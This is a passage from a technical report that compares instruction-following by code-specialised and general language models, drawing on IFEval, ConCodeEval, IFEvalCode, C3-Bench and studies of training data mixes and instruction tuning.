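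IFEval has a prompt-level score and an instruction-level score, each with a strict and a loose version. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which the answer follows every instruction, so it measures the same thing as CSR. The instruction-level score is the share of all 834 instructions that the answers follow. The loose versions don't penalise things like an introductory line.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran thousands of open models through the same tests until 2025, reports the average of the two strict scores. If a model fully satisfies P prompts and follows I instructions, then

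$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P}{541} + \frac{I}{834}\right)$$

With only about 1.5 instructions per prompt, errors compound much less than they do over CodeIF's 13 constraints per task.

### Two pairs on the same leaderboard

The table gives leaderboard scores for Alibaba's related 7B models, before and after instruction tuning, and for two 9B chat models from the Chinese company 01.AI.

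| Pair | Generalist | Coder | Generalist's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base models | 42.07 | 34.46 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 75.85 | 61.01 | 14.8 |
| Yi 9B, instruction-tuned | 60.46 | 48.17 | 12.3 |

The first of the instruction-tuned Qwen scores is on Qwen's page for the general instruction-tuned model. The second is in LLM Reference's *Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct*, which takes it from the leaderboard's archive. The base models' scores are in Qwen's *Adding Evaluation Results* and on Qwen's page for the base version of the code-specialised model.

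If we treat each score as a simple proportion of the 541 IFEval prompts, the gap between the tuned Qwen models is about 5.3 standard errors. On CodeIF, which has more than twice as many prompts, the gap between the same models is 0.8. About half of the IFEval gap existed before instruction tuning, but this split is rough because a point may be easier to gain at a score of 40 than at 70.

Larger coders score higher, but still below the 7B generalist. LLM Reference's *Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct* gives a score of 69.08, and Qwen's page for the 32B coder gives 72.65. The 32B coder's 3.2-point deficit could be chance, but a model with more than four times as many parameters would normally be well ahead. On CodeIF, the 32B coder met every constraint more than twice as often as the 7B generalist did, but this advantage with rules about code does not extend to rules about prose.

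Chat models are trained on requests wrapped in special markers, and leaving the markers out of a test can lower a model's score. If the leaderboard used them for only one of the two Qwen models, part of the gap between those models would come from the test. The Yi comparison doesn't have this problem, because Hugging Face lists the markers as switched on for both models.

The Yi scores also have enough decimal places to recover the two parts of the average. Only one combination of whole numbers fits each score:

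$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{298}{541}+\frac{549}{834}\right) = 0.604553 \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{228}{541}+\frac{452}{834}\right) = 0.481704$$

The general model, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, followed every instruction on 55.1% of prompts, compared with 42.1% for the code-specialised model, Yi-Coder-9B-Chat. This gap in CSR is 4.3 standard errors. Release date can't explain it, since the code-specialised model came out about three months later.

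Loss of general ability might explain some of it. Yi-Coder also scored lower on the leaderboard's five other tests, falling from 39.8% to 24.3% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 22.6% to 4.0% on competition mathematics. A model with such broad losses may write a poor 300-word summary for reasons mostly unrelated to how well it follows instructions.

Changes unrelated to code can lower IFEval scores just as much. 01.AI also released versions of its general chat models that accept longer inputs, up to about 16,000 tokens. The 9B long-input version scored 42.14, 18 points below the standard general model and 6 below the coder. The 34B long-input version scored 45.65, compared with 60.67 for the standard version. The sibling gaps are real differences between particular models, but code training is not necessarily the cause of a gap of 12 or 15 points.

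All of these models date from 2024, and IFEval has since become too easy to separate strong models. LLM Reference's *IFEval* listed a top score of 96.8 in November 2026, while Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 96.7. Developers ran many of these tests themselves under different settings, so the scores can't be used for close comparisons. Still, scores this high suggest that comparing a newer sibling pair would require a harder test.

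### Rules written as schemas

Programs often exchange structured information in text formats such as JSON, YAML and XML. A schema is a list of constraints, written in code, that describes what valid data must look like, such as which fields are required and what range a number must fall in.

In *ConCodeEval*, Kammakomati, Pimparkhede and colleagues (2024) tested how well models follow such constraints. They generated 602 schemas and expressed each in JSON, YAML, XML, Python and plain English. In the first of two tasks, a model reads a schema and must write a data sample that obeys it, in JSON, YAML or XML. A validator program checks the sample against the schema, and the model gets a point only if the sample meets every rule, so the score is a CSR. In the second task, the model is given a schema and a sample and classifies the sample as valid or invalid.

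A validator can correctly enforce a rule that nobody intended. In one example, a schema is meant to require a list containing between one and seven even numbers, and Granite 20B, an IBM model, wrote 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. Kammakomati and colleagues present this as a violation. Under the JSON Schema standard, however, such a rule limits only the number of matching items, and exactly seven of the eight are even, so the list should pass. It fails the schema as printed because the keyword "multipleOf" lacks its capital letter, so a validator would ignore the requirement for even numbers and count all eight items.

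The study's two general models are Llama 3 8B and 70B. CodeLlama 34B is a code-specialised model from the previous Llama generation. The three Granite models match IBM's Granite Code line in size, so they are almost certainly code-specialised too. The table gives the percentage of valid samples when the models wrote JSON without examples in the prompt.

| Model | JSON schema | YAML schema | XML schema | Python schema | English |
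|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (generalist) | 28.2 | 25.9 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Granite 8B | 47.5 | 47.0 | 18.9 | 10.2 | 52.3 |
| Granite 20B | 50.4 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 14.6 | 65.4 |
| Granite 34B | 53.3 | 52.1 | 18.7 | 17.7 | 69.7 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 58.4 | 48.0 | 8.8 | 13.7 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 70B (generalist) | 62.8 | 56.0 | 28.4 | 24.7 | 75.2 |

Llama 3 70B comes first in every column, and also when the models write YAML or XML. It is twice the size of the largest code-specialised model, so size alone may explain its lead. The 8B models are a fairer comparison, although they come from different companies. With a JSON schema, Granite 8B leads Llama 3 8B by 19.3 points, about seven standard errors. But across all 15 combinations of schema and output format, Granite leads in nine and Llama in six. For instance, when both models read a JSON schema and write YAML, Llama leads 29.2% to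 24.7%.

When the prompt contains no examples, the language used to write the schema matters more than the kind of model. Granite 8B succeeds at writing JSON between 10.2% of the time, with Python schemas, and 52.3%, with English ones, a spread of 42 points. Its largest lead over Llama 3 8B in any combination is 22 points. The output format also has a large effect. Given the rules in English, Granite 34B produces valid JSON 69.7% of the time, valid YAML 55.1% and valid XML only 10.9%.

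Every model, including those trained mainly on code, wrote valid JSON most often when the rules were in English. Rules written in Python gave some of the worst results, even though these models were trained on a great deal of Python. Kammakomati and colleagues suggest that a Python schema leads models to write ordinary Python instead of data that fits the schema. These results give developers using a coding model a reason to try describing the rules in plain English before writing them as code.

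When Kammakomati and colleagues added three worked examples to each prompt, Llama 3 8B's success rate with JSON schemas and JSON output rose from 28.2% to 48.3%, while Granite 8B's rose only from 47.5% to 51.2%, leaving a gap of 2.9 points, or about one standard error. The two models were within three points of each other in nine of the twelve combinations tested with examples, none of which used English schemas. The spread between representations also shrank, to 6 points for Granite 8B writing JSON.

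Llama 3 8B could evidently follow many of the schemas once it had examples of good answers. Granite 8B needed less help, which fits the idea that code training makes models familiar with data formats. The examples may have been unusually helpful, though, because the researchers chose them to resemble the prompts that models most often got wrong.

Being better at writing valid data did not make a model better at recognising it. Given the rules in English, Granite 34B wrote valid JSON 69.7% of the time but judged finished JSON samples correctly only 55% of the time, close to chance for a yes-or-no question. Llama 3 8B judged 63% correctly, despite writing valid samples less than half as often as Granite. A validator is therefore a better way to check a coding model's JSON than asking the model itself.

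Kammakomati and colleagues also examined which rules the two Llama models broke. The models often got data types and exact multiples wrong, but followed simple minimum and maximum values more reliably. Models missed rules near the start of a schema most often and rules near the end least often. With Zhong and colleagues' style rules, models instead neglected the middle of the list. One remedy in Kammakomati and colleagues' paper is constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the required format. This can enforce much of a schema with either kind of model, although some numerical rules may still need a validator afterwards.

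Newer models of either kind can follow formats well. In the Qwen Team's 2026 test of tool calls, the code-specialised Qwen3-Coder-Next and the generalist DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same.

### Models specialised in proteins and medicine

If specialisation in general makes models follow instructions less reliably, models specialised in subjects other than code should show the same weakness. *LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares general models with three biological ones, Evolla, EvoLlama and BioMedGPT. It uses 1,797 multiple-choice questions about proteins added to a public database after the start of 2025, to keep the answers out of the models' training data.

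None of the specialised models averaged above 32%, and all but two of the general models scored higher than that. Rong and colleagues noticed that the specialised models more often gave invalid or badly formatted answers, which probably lowered their scores. Choosing one option from a list is a very simple format, so these answers show a failure to follow instructions as well as a possible lack of knowledge.

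*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks using clinical text, such as extracting facts from health records. Its scores measure task success, so they are only indirect evidence about adherence to constraints. Most medical models scored lower than comparable general ones. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical scored 20.2 out of 100, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 29.0. MedGemma-27B scored slightly higher than the general Gemma-3-27B (40.8 to 39.9), but the difference was not statistically significant.

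Worked examples can greatly raise the scores of both specialised and general models. Adding five to each prompt raised the score of the medical model Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B from 14.2 to 33.1. In Yuan and colleagues' 2023 study, one example was enough to get the code model CodeGen-6B to use the required form. Wu and colleagues suggest that examples are particularly useful to specialised models whose tuning included few kinds of instruction. But examples helped 91 of the 95 models in *BRIDGE*, and they nearly doubled the score of the small generalist Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, from 12.7 to 24.4.

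These results are weak evidence about code-specialised models. Rong and colleagues describe their specialised models as small, and Wu and colleagues note that many medical models are built on older general models, so size and age could account for much of the difference. These specialised models were also trained very differently from a modern code model. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on tens of millions of instruction samples, and source code gives a model constant practice at exact form, unlike protein sequences and medical articles. Specialisation in medicine lowered scores much less when the starting model was large and recent. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model built on Qwen2.5-72B, scored 41.0 in *BRIDGE*, and the general Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 41.6.

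## How much the volume and mix of training data explain

Code-specialised models and generalists differ in how much text they trained on and how much of it was code. The amount of text explains little of the difference in how reliably models from the same family follow constraints. The share of code probably matters more, although most experiments on it measured reasoning or programming rather than adherence to constraints.

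### What the models trained on

The published pretraining figures in the table come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2025); Hui and colleagues; Guo, Zhu and colleagues' *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024); and Mishra, Stallone and colleagues' *Granite Code Models* (2024). For CodeLlama, the source is *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024).

| Model | Starting point | Pretraining tokens | Share of code |
|---|---|---|---|
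| Qwen2.5 (generalist) | Scratch | 18 trillion | No figure |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen2.5 | 5.5 trillion more | About 70% of the addition |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Scratch | 2 trillion | 87% |
| Granite Code 3B and 8B | Scratch | 4.5 trillion | 98% |
| Granite Code 20B and 34B | Scratch | 3.5 trillion | 97% |
| CodeLlama | Llama 2 | 0.5 to 1 trillion more | Mostly code |

Granite's shares follow from its two training phases. IBM used only code until the last 500 billion tokens, which were 80% code.

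The 70% for Qwen2.5-Coder describes only its later training. Let c be the share of code in Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens. Hui and colleagues added 5.2 trillion tokens of mixed data and then about 0.3 trillion of whole repositories. Counting the repositories as all code, the share over the model's entire pretraining is

$$\frac{18c + 0.7 \times 5.2 + 0.3}{18 + 5.5}$$

If c were 20%, which is only a guess, the result would be 32%. Qwen2.5-Coder was therefore trained on far more ordinary text than the code models trained from scratch. Only 3% of DeepSeek-Coder's data was unrelated to code, and that part was in Chinese. Its English text came from GitHub documentation and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

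Token counts also include repeated data. Guo and colleagues list 798 gigabytes of source code. At roughly three bytes per token, that is about 270 billion tokens, so reaching 87% of 2 trillion tokens would take six or seven passes over the same files.

### Testing the volume explanation

The amount of training alone can't explain why Qwen2.5-Coder clearly beats its general counterpart on CodeIF at 32B but doesn't lead at 7B or 14B. Hui and colleagues built each coder by training the Qwen2.5 model of the same size on another 5.5 trillion tokens. Assuming that every general model trained on the full 18 trillion, each coder has had 31% more pretraining than its counterpart. If adherence depended mainly on volume, the coder should therefore lead at every size.

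The coder's advantage is clear at 1.5B, absent at 7B and 14B, and clear again at 32B, so it neither grows nor shrinks steadily with model size. The same addition of training data comes to about 3,700 extra tokens per parameter at 1.5B and 170 at 32B. The advantage would grow with size if only large models had the capacity to absorb the extra tokens, and it would shrink with size if small models gained most from the extra practice. Neither explanation fits the results.

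The volume explanation fits the results for rules about prose even less well. On IFEval, the 7B generalist leads its code-specialised counterpart by almost 15 points, and about half of that gap already exists between the base models. The code-specialised model had more pretraining but followed the rules less reliably, so the content of the extra tokens evidently mattered more than their number.

Much of that content may not have been new to the model. The Qwen Team put Qwen2.5-Coder's training data into the general models' pretraining, and its instruction data into their tuning. Continued pretraining therefore changed the proportions of the coder's data more than it added new material. The overlap also means that the sibling pairs compare a model trained on a lot of this code with one trained on even more, so they can't show how a generalist trained without it would behave.

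Training volume may still explain some gaps between model families. In the English half of IFEvalCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scores 16.0% on adherence, while DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which was pretrained on less than a tenth as much data, scores 12.3%. Volume might also help explain why newer generalists such as Qwen3-8B beat DeepSeek-Coder-33B on CIFE. Alibaba's general pretraining data grew from 3 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5 to 7 trillion for Qwen2 and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, and Qwen3 came later still. But Alibaba also improved its data filtering and instruction tuning over those generations, so such comparisons can't isolate the effect of volume.

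Other comparisons count against this explanation. Granite-8B had more than twice as much pretraining as DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, but its adherence on IFEvalCode was lower (8.4% versus 12.3%, a gap of 2.6 standard errors). In *C3-Bench*, the general Qwen2.5-72B had nine times the pretraining and twice the parameters of DeepSeek-Coder-33B but followed instructions about method less often, although Qwen's score was suspiciously low.

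### Size helps only some code-specialised models

A larger model usually learns more from the same text, so one might expect adherence to rise with size in every family. Yang and colleagues tested several sizes of four code-specialised families on IFEvalCode. The table gives the models' English adherence scores in per cent.

| Family | 1.3B to 1.5B | 3B | 6.7B to 8B | 13B to 20B | 32B to 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
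| Qwen2.5-Coder | 11.4 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.3 | – | 12.3 | – | 12.3 |
| Granite Code | – | 8.9 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| CodeLlama | – | – | 13.1 | 12.7 | 8.2 |

(The figure for CodeLlama-34B is the mean of its eight language scores, because its published average repeats Granite-34B's.)

Qwen2.5-Coder improves with every increase in size, starting from 8.5% at 0.5B. Granite's four scores are within about one standard error of one another, so an elevenfold increase in size had no visible effect. DeepSeek-Coder improves up to 6.7B and then stops. CodeLlama gets worse as it gets larger, and about half of its decline comes from JavaScript, where adherence falls from 22% at 7B to 2% at 34B. A drop that steep in one language could come from a fault in the test run.

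Granite's larger models may have been undertrained. They had a trillion fewer tokens than the smaller ones, and IBM built the 34B model by stacking two trimmed copies of a partly trained 20B model. But their programming scores were still higher. Mishra and colleagues report that, on short problems in six programming languages, the instruction-tuned versions averaged 39.6% at 3B, 49.6% at 8B, 50.5% at 20B and 54.8% at 34B. DeepSeek-Coder had 2 trillion tokens at every size, and its correctness on IFEvalCode rose from 22.2% at 6.7B to 27.3% at 33B, while its adherence stayed the same. In both families, extra size improved programming without improving adherence.

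Tests of rules about prose show a similar contrast. In Hui and colleagues' own tests, Qwen2.5-Coder's IFEval score rose from 44.2 at 3B to 58.6 at 7B, 66.5 at 14B and 79.9 at 32B, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 38.6 at 16B and 40.9 at 236B. The figures for the smaller DeepSeek model need caution, as the same table shows it doing much better on MMLU-Pro than on the easier MMLU, possibly because two columns were swapped.

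Different starting points could explain why Qwen2.5-Coder benefits more from size than DeepSeek-Coder or Granite. Qwen2.5-Coder began as a general model trained on 18 trillion tokens, whereas the first DeepSeek-Coder and Granite trained almost entirely on code and text about code. However, CodeLlama also began as a general model and didn't improve with size, so a general starting point isn't enough. Instruction data also differs between the families, but if Yang and colleagues tested base versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, as their links suggest, instruction tuning can't have caused its steady rise on IFEvalCode.

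General models don't always improve with size either. On the same test, Qwen3's adherence is 24.2% with 32 billion parameters and 19.3% with 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active for each token.

### Data mixes scored on reasoning and programming

Several teams have varied the mix of data directly, though few of them measured adherence.

Hui and colleagues chose their 70% share of code after testing three mixes for the 7B model. The table shows some of the results. The last column averages all seven scores they report.

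| Share of code | Common programming tests | BigCodeBench | School maths | MMLU | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | **49.8** | **40.3** | 23.8 | 42.8 | 37.3 |
| 85% | 43.3 | 36.2 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 48.9 |
| 70% | 48.3 | 38.3 | **64.5** | **62.9** | **55.0** |

(The paper prints 31.3 as the average for pure code, but the seven scores average 37.3.)

Hui and colleagues write that the 70% mix outperformed the others, even those with more code. It had the highest average score, but pure code did slightly better on both programming measures. Adding text and maths greatly improved general knowledge and mathematical ability, and lowered programming scores by about two points. None of the seven scores measures how reliably a model follows constraints.

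Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models Reasoning*, varied the share of code in instruction tuning. They started with about 46,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and had GPT-3.5-turbo sort them into code, maths and everything else. After discarding the maths, they built three sets of about 10,000 conversations each, with 0%, 50% and 100% code. They tuned base models from six families on each set and tested them on twelve reasoning tasks, such as joining the last letters of several names, working out family relationships and solving word problems.

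| Base model | 0% code | 50% code | 100% code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 23.2 | 25.0 | **27.9** |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.7 | 29.2 | **30.6** |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.4 | **42.9** | 42.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.0 | 43.9 | **52.3** |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 42.2 | 44.9 | **47.4** |
| Gemma-7B | 22.3 | 23.7 | **30.0** |

All six models reasoned better on average after tuning on code alone than after tuning on general conversations alone. When code tuning corrected a mistake by Llama-2-13B, the new answer was in plain text 91% of the time, so the gain didn't come mainly from writing programs to find the answers. Code helped most with symbolic tasks such as joining letters, while models tuned on general conversations did better at arithmetic.

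This is good evidence about reasoning, but it doesn't show how reliably the models followed prompt constraints. GPT-3.5-turbo extracted the final answer from each response regardless of style, so a model that ignored a requested format could still get full marks.

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, ran a larger comparison. They built one set of 120,000 code instructions and another of 120,000 instructions without code, then compared four versions of each of 14 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters: untuned, tuned on code only, tuned on text only, and tuned on an equal mix. On natural-language tasks, either the code-only version or the mix came first 64% of the time, a modest advantage because two of four options would come first half the time by chance. On maths and code-understanding tasks, the figure was 86%. IFEval is only one of the seven natural-language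 tests, so the 64% mostly reflects knowledge and reasoning.

Waheed and colleagues also damaged the code before tuning. Disrupting its layout and syntax lowered scores more than disrupting its names and comments, especially in maths and programming. This fits the idea that models learn partly exact form from code, but learning a form is different from following a rule a user has just stated.

Training on more code isn't always best, even for programming. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2025), in *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models' Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*, fine-tuned the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on different mixes of code instructions and Alpaca, the general instruction set used to train the 2023 model of the same name. The scores are averages over two sets of short Python problems and their stricter versions.

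| Code examples | General examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | **67.1** |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 |
| 75,000 | 0 | 66.4 |

Replacing a tenth of the code examples with general ones raised the score slightly more (to 67.1) than adding 55,000 code examples did (to 66.4). The difference could easily be chance, since one problem in the smaller test set is worth 0.6 points of that set's score. Still, it is useful to match the larger training set's score with about a quarter of the data. These scores measure functional correctness, not adherence to the prompt's constraints.

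### Data mixes scored on adherence

The same paper includes two experiments that do measure whether models follow instructions. In the simpler one, each instruction is a rule for replacing part of a string of letters. Given the rule "aa becomes bac" and the string "caaba", the model must replace the first match and write "cbacba". The task requires no knowledge of the world and very little reasoning, so it measures instruction-following almost in isolation.

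Zhang, Wang and Charton trained networks from scratch, always on a million examples, and varied the number of different rules those examples covered. Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules couldn't apply new ones, even though they had thousands of examples of each rule they trained on. Networks did apply new rules well when they trained on more than about 1,000, despite having far fewer examples of each.

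Variety within one narrow type of rule was less useful. When the training rules all involved highly repetitive patterns, such as long runs of the same letter, networks failed on less repetitive ones. A mixture of several restricted types helped if it contained enough different rules. By analogy, a large set of varied programming requests might still not prepare a model for rules about prose, though replacing letters is very different from writing a 300-word summary.

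The other experiment used a real language model and IFEval. Zhang, Wang and Charton tuned Mistral-7B, a general base model, on 20,000 to 80,000 examples. The narrow set, UltraInteract, consists mostly of maths and programming problems, with some logic. In the mixed versions, 10,000 of the examples came from a general instruction set, either OpenOrca or Alpaca. The table gives the IFEval scores.

| Total examples | All narrow | 10,000 from Alpaca | 10,000 from OpenOrca |
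|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25.3 | 36.4 | **43.9** |
| 40,000 | 24.0 | 30.8 | **46.6** |
| 60,000 | 22.0 | 31.3 | **40.1** |
| 80,000 | 24.7 | 30.6 | **40.8** |

Quadrupling the narrow data had no visible effect on adherence, but replacing half of the smallest set with OpenOrca raised the IFEval score by 18.5 points, more than six standard errors. The average on the remaining tests also rose, from 47.3 to 49.0.

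A small share of general data produced most of the benefit. In the largest set, OpenOrca supplied only one example in eight, and the score was still 16 points higher than with narrow data alone. Hui and colleagues removed most instruction samples without code from Qwen2.5-Coder's tuning data. The OpenOrca result suggests that keeping more of them might have improved adherence to rules about prose. However, Qwen2.5-Coder was tuned on millions of examples, and an effect measured on tens of thousands may not hold at that scale.

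The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of code, because the narrow set contains a lot of maths. More varied instructions might be less helpful for a rule such as "use no for-loops", since it concerns code, which is a code-specialised model's usual subject.

Variety may not be the whole explanation either. Alpaca's examples are also general, but they raised the IFEval score by only 6 to 11 points, compared with 16 to 23 for the same number of OpenOrca examples. OpenOrca may cover more kinds of request, or its answers may better demonstrate how to fulfil them.

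## How much instruction tuning explains

Two teams fine-tuned code-specialised models on requests with many constraints and raised their adherence by 8 to 44 percentage points. The gaps between general and code-specialised Qwen2.5 models are smaller than the largest of these gains (at most 7 points on CodeIF and 15 on IFEval), so differences in instruction tuning could produce gaps of that size. It is harder to show that they did, because tuning also changes how much a model writes and when it stops, and many newer general models reason before answering, which could explain part of their lead.

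### Training a coder on constraints

Yang and colleagues, who built IFEvalCode, also ran the most direct test of instruction tuning's effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on programming requests with constraints to create ControlledCoder.

In forward generation, the team first picked types of constraint from a list and gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a web document about programming. The model then wrote a new question that included constraints of those types, along with an answer and two tests, one for correctness and one for adherence to the constraints.

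In backward generation, the model first wrote a coding question and its answer, then listed constraints that the answer already satisfied. For example, if the answer were a twelve-line function without loops, the list might include "use no loops" and "write at most 15 lines". The model then wrote the two tests.

The team kept only answers that passed both tests. It trained the model to write the tests as well as the answers, by minimising

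$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{8}\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(a\mid q,c)\right] - \sum_{k=1}^{8}\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(u\mid q,c)\right]$$

Here q is a question in programming language k, c is its constraints, a is the answer and u is the tests. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the answers and tests that passed the filter. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the training mostly made the coder more reliable at what it could already do some of the time.

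The table gives the published English scores, in per cent. In the later rounds, the tuned model helped to produce new training data.

| Training data | Correctness | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.9 | 20.7 |
| Forward constraints | 34.5 | 26.4 |
| Forward and backward constraints | 38.2 | 30.4 |
| Second round | 40.3 | 34.2 |
| Third round | 40.5 | 33.2 |

The fall in the third round is about eight problems out of 810, which could easily be chance. The final adherence score of 34.2 is a bigger concern, because ControlledCoder's adherence scores in the eight programming languages average only 28.6, although its correctness scores do average 40.3. With 28.6 as the final score, the total gain would be 7.9 points instead of 13.5. That is still 3.7 standard errors, and ControlledCoder would remain ahead of every other model on the English prompts. But an earlier stage's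 score of 30.4 would then be higher than the final score, so the changes between individual stages are unreliable.

Fine-tuning raised ControlledCoder's adherence from 16% to 30% in PHP and from 39% to 52% in Shell. The generalist Qwen3-32B had most of its lead over the coder in these two languages, where it scored 28% and 52%. Fine-tuning therefore closed the gap where it was widest, which suggests that heavy code pretraining had not made the coder permanently unable to follow these rules.

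It is less certain that the constraints in the training data caused the improvement. The starting model was probably a base version, so any instruction tuning might have produced some of the same gain. Correctness also rose by ten points, so the model learned more from the examples than how to follow constraints. A fairer comparison would include a copy of the model tuned on the same number of ordinary programming requests.

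The same team also built the training set and the test, and may have favoured similar constraints in each, so the gain could be smaller on CodeIF or SWE-IF. Backward generation also uses constraints that describe code the model wrote without being asked to follow them. Such examples give little practice at following rules that go against a model's habits, which Tang and Huang and colleagues found models were most likely to break.

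### Filling gaps in code to order

*C3-Bench* reports a much larger effect from training code-specialised models to fill gaps in code according to an instruction. The team cut pieces out of Python files from GitHub and had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct write an instruction for each missing piece, guided by 1,000 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like backward generation, this method derives the instruction from finished code. The team then removed training examples that overlapped with the benchmark and fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 200,000 of the rest.

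| Qwen2.5-Coder version | Passes tests | Follows instruction on method | Follows instruction on amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, base | 34.0% | 19.0% | 3.6% |
| 1.5B, ordinary instruction tuning | 22.9% | 0.7% | 8.0% |
| 1.5B, trained on this task | 39.7% | 29.6% | 66.8% |
| 32B, base | 58.1% | 38.7% | 5.2% |
| 32B, ordinary instruction tuning | 49.8% | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| 32B, trained on this task | 62.0% | 52.5% | 80.7% |

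After this training, the 1.5B coder followed instructions about the amount of code more often than OpenAI's o1 (59.6%) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50.8%). Even a code model this small could evidently write exactly three lines, or a single "if" block, but its ordinary instruction tuning had not taught it to do so on request.

Only working answers count towards the scores for method, so dividing those scores by the pass rate gives the share of working answers that follow the instruction. For the 32B coder, this share is 58% after ordinary tuning and 85% after the special training. GPT-4o, a generalist, reaches 90%. Training on the right examples therefore removes most of the difference between the ordinary coder and GPT-4o.

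The team also checked that models were responding to the instructions instead of meeting them by default. In tests on five models, removing the instructions from the prompts hardly changed pass rates but sharply reduced adherence.

In the table, the base version of the 32B coder scored 38.7% on following instructions on method, and the version with ordinary instruction tuning scored 28.8%. Either the tuning or the change of format could have caused the drop, because the two versions received different prompts. The base model's prompt used the special gap-filling markers from its pretraining, while the tuned model received a chat request and a program then extracted the code from its reply.

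### What ordinary tuning gains and loses

In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave base and instruction-tuned code models prompts in the same format. They found that instruction tuning usually helps a model write a missing function from a description, but often makes it worse at filling a gap between existing lines. They call this loss the "instruction-tuning tax".

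The table gives the percentage of answers that passed the tests before and after tuning. In class completion, the model writes one missing method of a class from a description in the comments. In BigCodeBench, it writes a whole function from the same kind of description. For HumanEval gaps, it fills in a single missing line, and for SAFIM gaps, it fills in a missing block, condition or library call in one of four programming languages.

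| Model | Class completion | BigCodeBench | HumanEval gaps | SAFIM gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.9 → 48.7 | 26.2 → 29.6 | 43.4 → 61.9 | 39.6 → 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 35.9 → 58.3 | 39.7 → 46.5 | 71.0 → 61.9 | 48.0 → 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 36.1 → 63.6 | 51.8 → 57.5 | 73.3 → 54.9 | 62.9 → 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 54.8 → 59.6 | 54.6 → 59.9 | 73.0 → 70.3 | 69.7 → 57.4 |
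| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 47.5 → 57.8 | 38.5 → 41.1 | 67.8 → 47.0 | 60.3 → 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 56.6 → 60.4 | 47.0 → 49.4 | 68.0 → 70.6 | 64.3 → 11.0 |

These scores measure functional correctness, but many of the failures are close to failures of adherence. Chang and colleagues sorted 50 failed answers from each model on each benchmark by cause. Applying their percentages to the total number of failures gives a rough count for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

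| Cause of failure | Class completion, base | Class completion, tuned | HumanEval gaps, base | HumanEval gaps, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded extra code | 15 | 79 | 30 | 189 |
| Stray prose | 132 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 107 | 73 | 240 | 205 |

With samples of only 50, some of these counts could be off by about 30, but the main changes are much larger. On class completion, tuning nearly eliminated stray prose. On HumanEval gaps, the tuned model failed more often because it kept writing after it had filled the gap, as a chat assistant might to be helpful. It didn't write more wrong code, but it more often broke the unstated rule that a prompt with a one-line gap calls for that line and nothing else.

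The 33B DeepSeek-Coder's fall from 64.3% to 11.0% on SAFIM probably has a similar cause. The same model improved slightly at filling gaps in HumanEval code, so a loss of programming ability is unlikely to explain the drop.

The DeepSeek results on HumanEval gaps call for caution because the paper's figures conflict. In the problem-by-problem comparison, the tuned 6.7B model solves 81 problems that the base model misses and fails 37 that the base model solves, a net gain of 44. Yet its overall score is 21 points lower than the base model's. The researchers may have cleaned up the answers differently for the two calculations.

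Chang and colleagues also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two public instruction sets from the Magicoder project, the first with 75,000 examples and the second with 110,000, and tested the model at twelve points during training. After 5% of the first set, about 20 minutes of training, its class-completion score had risen from 35.9% to 50.5%. The score reached 59.3% by the end of the first set and did not improve with the second.

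That early jump suggests that tuning first teaches a model how to present an answer. The harder examples in the second set mattered more for DS-1000, where the model was instructed to output only the code that continues a given solution. The model scored 14.6% there after the first set and 33.2% after a fifth of the second. Magicoder's second set contains simple requests rewritten to be more complicated, which may have given the model more practice at following detailed instructions.

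Chang and colleagues' tuned model lost much less gap-filling ability than Alibaba's own. It scored 70.1% on HumanEval gaps, compared with 71.0% for the base model and 61.9% for Alibaba's tuned model. The size of the loss therefore depends on the training recipe, and developers may be able to avoid much of it.

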